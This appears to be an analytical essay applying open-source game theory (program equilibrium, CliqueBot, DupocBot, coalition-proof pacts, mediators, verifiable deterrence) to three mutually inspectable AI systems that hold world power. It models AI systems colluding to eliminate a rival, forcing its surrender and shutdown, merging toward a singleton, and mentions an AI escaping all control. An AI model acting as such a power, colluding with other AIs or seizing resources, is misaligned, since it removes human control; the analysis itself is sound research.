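# Mutual inspection among advanced AI systems and the balance of power

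## Powers that can read each other's decision procedures

Actors are mutually inspectable when each can examine the others' decision procedures well enough to predict what they will do. The idea comes from game theory, where researchers have studied programs that read one another's code before acting. It matters to world politics because advanced AI systems are also programs. Governments have always had to guess at their rivals' intentions from speeches, troop movements and spies' reports, but an AI system's decision procedure is, at least in principle, a file that a rival could open and study. If such systems come to hold real power, or if states and firms hand large decisions over to them, some of that guessing might end.

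The simplest case with more than two parties has three AI systems, A, B and C, each controlling about a third of the world's computing capacity, industry and weapons. Each is a power, meaning an actor strong enough to matter to the survival of the others. A state or a firm together with its AI systems can also be a power. Each of the three can read the code of the other two. A century later, all three might still exist, having left one another alone. Two of them might have destroyed the third, or taken it over without a fight. Or all three might have agreed to merge. Readable code matters for each of these outcomes because it lets a power check that another will come to its defence, and lets two powers check that neither will back out of a plot against the third.

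### Choosing programs instead of moves

The basic result about readable programs concerns two players and a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. With the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first in each pair):

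| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 0 when each could have had 2 by cooperating. For two powers, "cooperate" might mean leaving the other alone and "defect" might mean attacking it.

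The usual way to encourage cooperation is to repeat the game, so that a player who defects today can be punished tomorrow. Repetition is little help where the stakes are highest, because a nuclear war is fought only once, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way to get cooperation in a single round by having each player submit a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. The programs can read each other's text before each picks a move. The method relies on an observation Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with itself. A program can therefore carry out a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I do X if your decision procedure does Y".

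A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, from which no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Formally, the programs (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) form a program equilibrium if *U*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ′, *p*₋ᵢ) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) for every player *i* and every alternative program *p*ᵢ′, where *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff and *p*₋ᵢ denotes the other players' programs. It is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

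Tennenholtz's own example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea further back, to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and later writers named the program CliqueBot. When both players submit it, the texts match and each earns 2. If A tries to cheat by submitting anything else, the texts no longer match, so B's CliqueBot defects and A earns 0 by defecting or -1 by cooperating. A can no longer get the payoff of 3 that made cheating attractive, because that requires B to cooperate, and CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy.

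CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy that differs only by a comment, a note in the code that has no effect on what the program does. CliqueBot defects against it. Two AI systems from different builders would differ far more, so an exact-copy rule would make them defect against each other even if both were willing to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) therefore sought programs that are robust, meaning that their cooperation does not depend on identical code, and unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

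DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", comes from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). It takes the opponent's code and searches all proofs up to *k* characters long for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

Cheating also fails against DupocBot. If B has submitted DupocBot, A can earn more than 2 only by defecting while DupocBot cooperates, which would give A 3. But DupocBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that A's program will cooperate, and a sound proof system, one that proves only true statements, has no such proof for a program that defects. If A's program defects, DupocBot defects too and A earns 0. If A's program cooperates, A earns 2 when DupocBot can prove that cooperation within *k* characters and -1 when it cannot, so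 A does best with a program that cooperates and is easy to understand.

DupocBot's behavior against a copy of itself is harder to predict, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's proof search before it can finish its own. For large enough *k* the two copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what the copies would do, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both would defect.

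The payoffs to various opponents, with *k* large, show how much the two programs differ:

| Opponent | Earns against CliqueBot | Earns against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 |
| A copy with one comment added | 0 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | 0 | 0 |
| A program that always cooperates | -1 | 2 |

Readable programs don't always end up cooperating. Two programs that always defect are also in program equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The details of a rule can matter too. Critch and colleagues also studied CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot, but two large CupodBots defect against each other. Each finds a proof that the other will defect, through the same self-fulfilling reasoning that leads two DupocBots to cooperate. When DupocBot plays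 CupodBot, neither finds a proof, so each falls back on its default. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets -1. Critch and colleagues had left that match as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it in 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

Tennenholtz's set-up also has a computer that accepts both programs and runs them as submitted, so the code each side reads is the code that acts. A, B and C have no equivalent. Each would have to convince the others that the code it discloses is complete, that this code controls its actions, and that it will still do so next year.

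Researchers call this field open-source game theory. Here "open-source" means only that the parties can read one another's decision procedures, whereas in everyday talk about AI, an open-source model is one that the public can download. Two powers could open their code to each other's inspectors and to no one else, and the theory would treat both as open source. A company could also publish a model for anyone to download while its rivals learned little about how the company itself decides, or even about what the model would do in a crisis. The "code" does not have to be software. Critch and colleagues apply their results to institutions that read each other's bylaws and operating procedures, and Duclaux and colleagues count model weights (the learned numbers inside an AI system), company bylaws and government constitutions as programs.

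### One power or several, and stable in what sense

A multipolar world has several independent powers, while in a unipolar world one power decides what happens. Scholars of international relations often treat a world with two great powers as a separate case, called bipolar. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, described a widely accepted view that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. Writers on AI use the words more loosely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, contrasts "unipolar" scenarios, such as a government taking over the AI laboratories or a single AI system escaping all control, with decentralised ones.

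A singleton is a related but broader idea. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that did little more than keep the peace would all qualify. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that consists of a moral code everybody follows and enforces, so a sufficiently strict treaty among A, B and C might also count as one.

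The word "stability" causes more trouble because it has at least three senses, and people who disagree about whether a balance of power is stable are often using different ones.

Stability can mean the absence of war. Powell (1996) uses the word this way in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, where he asks whether war is more likely when two states are evenly matched or when one is much stronger. Stability can also mean that no power is eliminated. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) call this system stability, which holds when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty.

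The most demanding sense of stability is that the powers' shares of resources do not change. Niou and colleagues call their version resource stability, and it allows shares to shift because one economy does better than another, but not because one state takes from another. This exception could matter a good deal among AI systems, where a power might pull far ahead through its own research without taking anything from its neighbours. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, describes a resource-stable system as frozen, and notes that it must also keep all its members, since no player can fall to zero if no shares move. But a system can keep all its members while their shares rise and fall.

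A power can be eliminated without a war. Suppose that A and B agree to act together against C, and that C reads their code and finds the agreement is real. C puts its chance of winning a war at 5% and the cost of fighting at 10% of everything there is to win. Powell values a war as the chance of winning everything minus the cost, which for C is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. Giving up everything is worth 0, so C does better to surrender all it has than to fight. It signs a treaty under which A and B take over its computers, factories and weapons in stages, and it shuts down at the end of the last stage. This outcome is stable if stability means no war, but not if it means that no power is eliminated or that shares do not change, because three powers have become two and each survivor has gone from a third of the world to half.

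Inspection makes that outcome easier to reach. In Powell's model, war happens only under uncertainty. When each state knows the other's payoffs, including its costs of fighting, bargaining never breaks down, however lopsided the balance of power. The model has only two sides and holds their relative strength fixed, so it fits the example only if A and B are treated as one side. Still, its logic bears on the argument that transparency brings peace. Transparency may well do so, but the weaker side may cease to exist under the terms of that peace.

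### Two answers

One answer to the question about A, B and C is that mutual inspectability leads towards a single power. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. Companies that trade must bargain, enforce contracts and accept not knowing what the other side knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but find it harder to keep their managers and staff working towards the owners' goals. Dai suggested that merging, by which he meant something like creating a third AI system to take over from the first two, might be much more attractive for AI systems than for companies. A later online essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that the ability to coordinate with other AI systems is probably important to an AI system's competitiveness. On this view, powers that can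 read each other will form tighter and tighter combinations, those left out will join or lose, and the process has no obvious place to stop before one is left. Bostrom, arguing on more general grounds, thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

The other answer is that mutual inspectability can keep several powers in existence. A, B and C could each adopt a mutual-defence program, a readable rule to leave the others alone and to join in punishing any party that attacks or abandons the rule. Each could check that the other two would carry out the punishment, so none would expect to gain by attacking. The same access could let them verify agreements to limit weapons, which states have often refused to sign because they could not tell whether the other side was keeping its word. Conitzer and Oesterheld think that AI may help with nuclear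 disarmament and the prevention of wars by improving monitoring and transparency. On this view, all three powers would still exist a century later, without having to trust or like each other or want the same things.

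## What three mutually readable powers can agree on

Game theory gives some support to both answers. Readable programs can sustain peace among A, B and C, but they can just as well sustain a pact by which A and B destroy C. The outcome depends mainly on how much the attackers would lose in a conquest and on whether two powers can leave an agreement together.

### The commitment folk theorem

A folk theorem is a result about which outcomes players can sustain in equilibrium. The best-known ones concern games that the same players repeat without end. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, almost any outcome is possible in such games, provided that no player ends up worse off than if all the others had set out to hurt it. That minimum is the player's floor. In symbols, player *i*'s floor is

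*v*ᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of (max over σᵢ of *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)),

where σᵢ is player *i*'s strategy and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else. The others pick whatever is worst for player *i*, and player *i* then makes the best of it.

Tennenholtz applied the idea to a single round. Two players who submit readable programs can reach, in equilibrium, any pair of payoffs that they could produce by randomizing independently and that gives each player at least their floor. The construction extends CliqueBot by having each program play its part of the agreed outcome against a copy of itself and, against any other program, play the strategy that holds the other player to their floor.

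Independent randomizing leaves some good outcomes out of reach. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, discuss a game in which two players each fight over a prize or give way:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A player who fights gets at least 2, so each player's floor is 2. Both do well if they toss a fair coin to decide who gives way, since each then gets 5 on average. If they randomize separately, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. The best equal result is then only 3⅛ each on average, when each fights with probability 5/8.

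Kalai and colleagues show how the players can each get 5 without an outside referee to toss the coin. Each player submits a plan (here, the fair coin toss), a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the plans match, a fixed formula adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. A player who picks a number at random makes the draw fair whatever the other picks. If the plans differ, both fall-back actions take effect. Each player has chosen a fall-back that holds the other to 2, so proposing a different plan earns at most 2 instead of 5. Commitment is voluntary, since each player can instead submit a neutral device that ignores the arrangement and simply plays the game. Kalai and colleagues proved that such devices let two players in any finite game sustain every feasible payoff that gives each player at least their floor.

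Most of the proofs cover only two players. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) describes Tennenholtz's result as a theorem about two-player games, and the formal framework that Duclaux and colleagues published in 2026 also has two players. Kalai and colleagues prove their main theorem for two players, then remark that the same technique works for any number if the players who punish a deserter can coordinate. Coordination matters because two punishers who act separately may get in each other's way or leave a gap that the deserter can use. Powers that read each other's programs seem well placed to coordinate, since one punisher can check what the other is going to do before joining in.

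These results also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information by letting a player's program reveal that information on condition that the other player's program does the same. The paper gives conditions under which the players still reach an efficient outcome.

C's floor, the least that A and B can hold it to, depends on how much harm they can do to it together. If they can do little, the floor is high, and every equilibrium has to leave C with nearly as much as it could defend alone. If they can overrun C, its floor is whatever a conquered power gets to keep, which may be nothing. When any two of the three powers can overrun the third, all three floors are close to zero, and the folk theorem rules out almost no outcome.

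### Two equilibria among powers of 3, 4 and 5

Suppose that A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and that each power's wealth equals its strength. Each power either keeps the peace or attacks one of the others. To keep the example simple, an attack by one power alone fails and gains nothing. An attack by two powers on the same target always succeeds, since even the weakest pair has a combined strength of 7 against 5. The winners take all of the victim's wealth, pay a total war cost of *K*, and split the profit evenly unless they have agreed otherwise. Let *K* be 2 for now.

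The mutual-defence program could be the following rule:

- If both of the other programs are copies of this one, keep the peace.
- If exactly one of them is different, attack the power that submitted it.
- If both are different, keep the peace.

The rule could look for proofs instead of copies, as DupocBot does, but checking for copies is easier to follow. When all three powers submit this program, nobody attacks, and A, B and C get 3, 4 and 5. If A submits anything else, B and C both attack it, so A gets 0 instead of 3. Similarly, B would lose 4 and C would lose 5. No power gains by changing its program alone, so this is a program equilibrium.

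Suppose A and B submit a different program, which attacks C if the partner has submitted the same program and otherwise keeps the peace. C submits a program that always keeps the peace. A and B take C's 5 and lose 2 in the war, then split the net gain of 3 equally. A ends with 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, B with 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, and C with nothing.

This is also a program equilibrium. If A submits a different program, B's program does not attack, and A cannot conquer anyone alone, so A gets at most 3. If B deviates instead, it gets at most 4 for the same reason. C can read the whole pact but gets 0 whatever program it submits, because A's and B's programs attack regardless.

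The same reasoning works for the other two pairs, so the game has at least four equilibria:

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| A and B attack C | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 10 |
| A and C attack B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| B and C attack A | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

If the powers can also make payments, even a world in which C owns all 12 is a program equilibrium. All three could adopt a rule under which A and B give everything they own to C, and any two powers attack a third that breaks the rule. If A refuses to pay, B and C attack it and it gets 0, the same as if it had paid. All these outcomes are possible for the same three powers with the same access to each other's code.

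The theorem does not determine which outcome occurs, so something else must. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real estate office with an unlimited supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that ordinary conversation beforehand would usually lead the two to the same contract. Conversation is less reassuring with three powers, because A and B can talk without C.

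### When two powers leave together

The mutual-defence program deters one deserter but not two. If A and B switch to the attacking program together, C's program detects both changes, but C has no partner left to help punish them. A's payoff rises from 3 to 4.5, and B's from 4 to 5.5. Program equilibrium allows this because it requires only that no player can gain by changing its program alone. Adding binding payments does not by itself solve the problem. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) uses a mediator to make both payments and recommended actions binding on those who join, but the result is still a Nash equilibrium, which guarantees only that no player gains by deserting alone.

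*Mediators and Truthful Voting*, by Peleg and Procaccia, gives an example of the same weakness. Five voters choose among four candidates, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Two voters like candidate *a* best, while the other three each have a different favorite and all put *a* last. If everyone votes honestly, *a* wins with two votes. A single voter who lies is easy to punish, because the other four can elect the candidate that voter likes least. But the three who dislike *a* can agree to vote for *b*, and the remaining two cannot overturn a majority. Three powers are in a worse position, because a pair that leaves faces only one other power.

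An arrangement is coalition-proof if no group can leave it together and make every member better off. This test counts all joint departures, including those that depend on a binding pact. Game theorists often use the term for a weaker test. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, study players who can talk but cannot bind themselves, and count only joint departures that would hold up without enforcement. The stronger test is the right one here because powers that can verify each other's commitments may be able to bind themselves.

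Suppose, then, that pacts bind and that the powers can transfer wealth to one another. Let *x*_A, *x*_B and *x*_C be the shares that the three hold under some peace, adding up to 12. If A and B attack C, they end up with everything less the cost of the war, which is 12 − *K*. Under the peace they had 12 − *x*_C. The attack therefore brings them

(12 − *K*) − (12 − *x*_C) = *x*_C − *K*.

If C holds more than *K*, the cost of taking what a power has, A and B can attack C and divide what is left after that cost so that both gain, and the peace is not coalition-proof. The same test applies to attacks on A and on B, so a peace passes all three exactly when no power holds more than *K*.

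The core is the set of ways to divide wealth that no group could improve on for all its members by acting alone. The calculation gives two thresholds, at *K* = 4 and *K* = 5.

When *K* is below 4, the core is empty. Three shares that are each at most *K* would add up to less than 12, so under any peace at least one power holds more than *K* and is worth attacking. Dividing the spoils of a conquest is not stable either. A war destroys *K*, so all three powers could agree to transfer the same wealth peacefully and share what they saved. The threshold of 4 is a third of total wealth because the largest of three shares is always at least a third.

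When *K* is at least 4 but less than 5, the core contains some peaceful divisions but not the existing one. At *K* = 4, the only one is an equal split of 4, 4 and 4. At *K* = 4.5, more divisions are possible, but C has to give up at least 0.5 because it would still be worth attacking with its original 5. One such division is 3, 4.5 and 4.5.

When *K* is 5 or more, the existing shares of 3, 4 and 5 are coalition-proof, because attackers of C, the richest target, would lose at least as much as they gained.

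| War cost *K* | Pair's gain from attacking C at shares 3, 4, 5 | Peaceful divisions that are coalition-proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 1 | Only 4, 4, 4 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | Any with no share above 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | Any with no share above 5, including 3, 4, 5 |

In the middle range, peace holds only if the transfer has already happened and is final. Suppose *K* is 4 and C has only promised to give 1 to A. B and C could jointly cancel the payment and keep the 9 they own between them, rather than the 8 they would have after an equal split. A is too weak to collect the debt alone. But if C keeps its 5, it is again worth attacking. A redistributed peace therefore needs C to hand over real resources, such as factories or computing capacity, in a form it cannot take back.

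The powers' ability to read each other affects these thresholds only through the assumption that their pacts bind. The cost of conquest protects the balance. To protect the existing shares, a war must cost the attackers 5 out of the world's total wealth of 12, or about 42%. A war that wrecks the factories it is fought over might cost that much, but a takeover through software that left the factories running might cost very little, and then no peace among the three would be coalition-proof.

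Readability can still help by making an attack less profitable. Suppose *K* is 2 and C adopts a rule to destroy 3 of its 5 units of wealth if anyone attacks it. A and B would then take only 2 units and spend 2 on the war, leaving no profit. They can learn this in advance by reading C's program, but the rule deters them only if they believe C would carry it out, which is the usual difficulty with threats of retaliation.

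Peaceful growth can also undo the balance. If C raises its wealth and strength from 5 to 6 through its own research, a war cost of 5 no longer protects it, because attackers can now seize 6. A and B can still win together, with 7 against 6, but not once C reaches 7. A power that pulls ahead is thus, for a time, both the most rewarding target and still beatable.

### Bidding for partners

With *K* back at 2 and the core empty, two of the powers can always replace an agreement with one they both prefer. Suppose A and B agree to attack C, for payoffs of 4.5 to A, 5.5 to B and 0 to C. C can propose that A join it in attacking B instead, and that the two of them then divide everything they own equally. A and C would each get 5, so both prefer this. B can then propose to C that they attack A, with 4.5 for B and 5.5 for C. A, which would now get 0, offers B the original deal again. This would raise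 A's payoff to 4.5 and B's from 4.5 to 5.5, so B accepts and the powers return to the first agreement.

Tribute does not make a settlement stable. C could avert an attack by A and B by proposing a peace that gives A 5, B 6 and C 1, which all three prefer to a war that leaves them with 4.5, 5.5 and 0. But A and C could then attack B and share 10 between them, whereas the peace gives them only 6. The core is empty, which means that under any settlement, some pair could do better by attacking the third power.

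In practice the bidding stops when two powers make a pact that neither can revoke. Readable programs make such pacts easier, because A can verify that B's program is now fixed and will attack on schedule. Each power therefore has a reason to hurry, since one that is still negotiating when the other two commit loses everything, even if it was about to make the best offer. The theory does not predict which pair will form, and the strongest power may be left out.

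The bidding also depends on the winners being free to negotiate how they split the gains. Suppose they always split their profit evenly, by custom or because they cannot transfer wealth. A then gets 4.5 from attacking C but only 4 from attacking B, and B gets 5.5 from attacking C but only 4.5 from attacking A. So A and B are each other's best partners, and no group can offer either of them more. The pact against C is then coalition-proof and the mutual-defence agreement is not, so A and B destroy C, the richest power.

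All of this assumes that the pact also covers what happens after C is gone, when A has 4.5 and B has 5.5. If promises cannot bind them, A might refuse to join B.

### What a mediator adds

A cleverer program might seem able to preserve peace at *K* = 2. Game theorists have studied this question through mediators, which are reliable parties that offer to act for any player who agrees. A mediator cannot force anyone to accept, but it can make its actions depend on who has accepted. *Group Dominant Strategies*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, describes the offer as a conditional contract, which makes a mediator similar to a readable program. If A, B and C all wrote the same contract into their programs and could check one another's copies, they might not need an outside mediator.

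A mediator can make an outcome hold against groups. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both players accept the mediator's offer, it cooperates for both. If only one accepts, it defects for that player. Each player gets 4 when both accept, but a player who declines alone gets at most 1, and the two cannot both get more than 4 by declining together. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a strong mediated equilibrium, in which everyone accepts the mediator's offer and no group of any size can leave and make all its members better off.

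They proved that every symmetric game (one in which the players are interchangeable) with a non-empty core has a strong mediated equilibrium, and that this equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff. Three identical powers with 4 each would meet both conditions once *K* reached 4, because no pair could then profit from a war. For smaller groups, Monderer and Tennenholtz have a result that does not require a non-empty core. In a symmetric game with *n* players, a mediator can secure an outcome against every group of up to *k* players if *k*! (1 × 2 × … × *k*) divides *n*. This guarantees protection against pairs when the number of players is even. Three powers have no such guarantee, and some three-player games have an equilibrium that holds against pairs while others have none. Four identical powers would always have one, but the theorem would not protect them against three acting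 together, because 3! is 6, which does not divide 4.

Powers of 3, 4 and 5 are not interchangeable, so these theorems don't cover them. Inequality can weaken mediators a good deal. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues studied players who each choose a machine to run a computing job, where a crowded machine is slower. A mediator can always achieve the best possible total when all the jobs are the same size, but when the sizes differ, it sometimes can do no better than the best ordinary Nash equilibrium.

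The deeper obstacle for the three powers is that a mediator works by punishing those who leave, and it can punish only through the players who stay. Peleg and Procaccia treat an outcome as safe if, whenever a group deviates, the remaining players can respond so that at least one member of the group fails to gain. They show that, for voting rules and similar games, the safe outcomes are exactly those in the core, which is defined by what each group has the power to force. Their result covers a mediator that sees only who has left and one that also sees what those players are doing and can tailor its response. The core differs slightly between the two cases because better information can make punishment more effective. But if A and B have left and *K* is 2, the mediator can act only through C. Even if it knows every detail of the attack, C has no move that would take away A's or B's profit.

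Researchers who train AI agents to use mediators have so far worked on the easier problem of agents who act alone. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents it served, in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they trained it only to maximize the agents' total payoff, agents sometimes refused its services or exploited those who had accepted. They fixed this by adding constraints that made accepting worthwhile for each agent. They left protection against groups of agents acting together to future work, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

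Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz point out that a mediator able to see everyone's actions and impose unlimited fines could make any outcome stable, but they set this case aside because such a mediator would rarely exist. Among A, B and C, the mediator would have to be strong enough to collect a fine from any two of them at once. It could then protect C, but it would be close to a singleton itself.

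## Deterrence that rivals can check

C's threat to destroy part of its own wealth is hard to believe because C would gain nothing by carrying it out once an attack had begun. Most threats of retaliation that would also harm the retaliator have this weakness. With mutual inspection, a power could remedy it by letting rivals read the procedure that decides whether to retaliate, which governments have never been able to do. But rivals who study that procedure might also learn how to stop it.

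### Why a threat has to be visible

A country's threat to fight if invaded needs no proof, because the country would want to fight anyway. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied a harder kind of threat, to do something that would hurt both sides and that the threatener would have no reason to do once the threat had failed. Such a threat works only if the threatener has bound itself to carry it out and the other side knows this.

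Schelling illustrates this with a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows its worth to him, so she doesn't believe him when he says he won't pay more than $16,000. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even a dollar more would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet doesn't help the buyer if the seller never hears of it, or if she can find the third person and pay for the buyer's release.

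*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses an extreme case from *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but the machine doesn't deter anyone because the Soviets have kept it secret.

Governments can seldom commit themselves as firmly as the buyer does with his bet. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard French people doubt American troops would defend France. Leaders have tried to remove such doubts by presenting retaliation as automatic. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". In October 1962 John F. Kennedy announced that a nuclear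 missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. But his administration's policy was to respond in proportion to the provocation, and Schelling could not be sure Kennedy meant what he said.

Schelling worried that the Soviets would always expect the Americans to think again and give them one more chance. A rival who could read the defender's whole decision procedure could check whether it has a branch for thinking again. If it has none, and if the code on display is the code that will act, the rival has no reason left to doubt the defender's will. Schelling also imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind anyone who says them, and remarked that nations have no such simple way to commit themselves. Powers would gain a simple way to do so if they could read one another's programs.

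Rivals also need to believe that good behavior will spare them. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, measures the deterrent value of a threat as the chance that the threatener punishes a provocation minus the chance that it punishes without one. If a power would certainly strike after an attack but has an 80% chance of striking without one, the difference is only 0.2. Myerson expects weak countries to have more trouble proving their resolve and strong countries more trouble proving their restraint. A power can prove both by letting rivals read the rule it follows. Proving restraint would matter most for a power that is pulling ahead, since the others have most reason to fear it.

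Exact rules can leave loopholes. Schelling wanted threats to leave little room for judgment, because a threatener with discretion will look for a way out once the threat has failed. Myerson warns that no finite set of words captures exactly what the threatener wants to prevent. Because an adversary may find a way to do the harm while obeying the literal wording, Myerson would state general principles and let neutral observers interpret them. Readable programs make this problem worse. If C's rule is to retaliate when more than 100 missiles cross its border, an attacker will send 100. If the rule is subtler, an attacker with a copy can test thousands of plans against it until one goes unpunished.

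Mutual inspection gives C a partial answer. Schelling thought that a threat had to be tied to visible actions, such as carrying a weapon, because nobody can see an intention. If C can read the attacker's decision procedure, it can also see the attacker's intention, so its rule can cover plans as well as actions.

A retaliation rule also has to be in place before the rival commits. Schelling points out that someone who expects a threat can defend against it by committing first. If A has already fixed a program that attacks C whatever C does, C's rule can no longer deter A and only ensures that both suffer. In the "cross my heart" society, the first firm offer wins, and two people who make incompatible offers at once get no deal. Powers therefore have the same reason to hurry with threats as with pacts.

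### Pacts that depend on who else joins

Collective security means that a group of countries promises to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. The promise is hard to believe because each member would rather leave the fighting to others, and because nobody wants to be the only one who turns up. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes a game called the Stag Hunt that fits the second difficulty. Here it describes two small powers deciding whether to fight a large aggressor:

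| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join the defence | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Stay out | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each power here wants to join if the other will, unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a power believes the other will join with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from joining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from staying out. Joining is better only when *p* is above one half. A power that puts the chance at 40% expects 1.2 from joining and 1.4 from staying out, so it stays out. Two powers that both want to fight together can therefore end up with 1 each because each doubts the other will join.

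A readable program can remove the doubt. Suppose one power submits a rule like DupocBot's, which joins if it can prove that the other program will join in return and otherwise stays out:

| The other power's program | Always stay out | Always join | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always joins | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional rule | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The columns give the power's payoff from each program it might choose. The conditional rule never yields less than staying out and sometimes yields more, so a power can adopt it without estimating how loyal its ally is. It is also safer than an unconditional promise to join, which yields 0 if the ally stays out.

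The same idea works for larger groups. Suppose ten small powers of equal strength face an aggressor that any five of them could defeat. Each could adopt a mutual-defence program that takes effect once five parties have adopted it and defends only those who have. The first four to sign take no risk, and the small powers and the aggressor can all count the members before committing their forces. The program can be open to any party, including the aggressor, which gains the same protection by giving up the attack. This supplies the restraint that Myerson asks for, since an aggressor that signs knows that the others will leave it alone. Schelling suggested that treaties between strong and weak nations might best be seen as a way for the strong to give up "an embarrassing freedom of choice". A power gives up that freedom more completely by adopting a program it cannot revoke than by signing a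 treaty.

A mutual-defence pact is also harder to break from inside when it has more members. In the world of 3, 4 and 5, any two powers could leave together and overrun the third. Among ten equal powers, at least six would have to leave together to outnumber the rest.

The programs in an automatic pact must correctly identify who attacked. Mueller makes this point about threats of punishment in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). It is obvious who launched a large missile strike, but it may not be obvious who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Members of an ordinary alliance can argue about the evidence before they fight, but if ten powers had programs that responded automatically, a single report blaming the wrong country would bring all ten into the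 war.

### A threshold for deterrence

A power's will to retaliate is of little use if it has nothing left to retaliate with. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says the question of will "rests on top of" whether a force can survive an attack and strike back. Inspection affects both will and this ability, and a small model shows how they combine.

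An attacker gains *G* if no retaliation comes and loses *L* if it does. Let *q* be its belief that the defender will try to retaliate, and *s* the chance that the attack disables the means of doing so. Retaliation then comes with probability *q*(1 − *s*). The attacker's expected payoff is

*G*[1 − *q*(1 − *s*)] − *L* *q*(1 − *s*),

which is negative, so that attack doesn't pay, when

*q*(1 − *s*) > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

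With *G* = 5 and *L* = 20, the threshold is 5/25, or 0.2. Any chance of retaliation above 20% deters the attacker.

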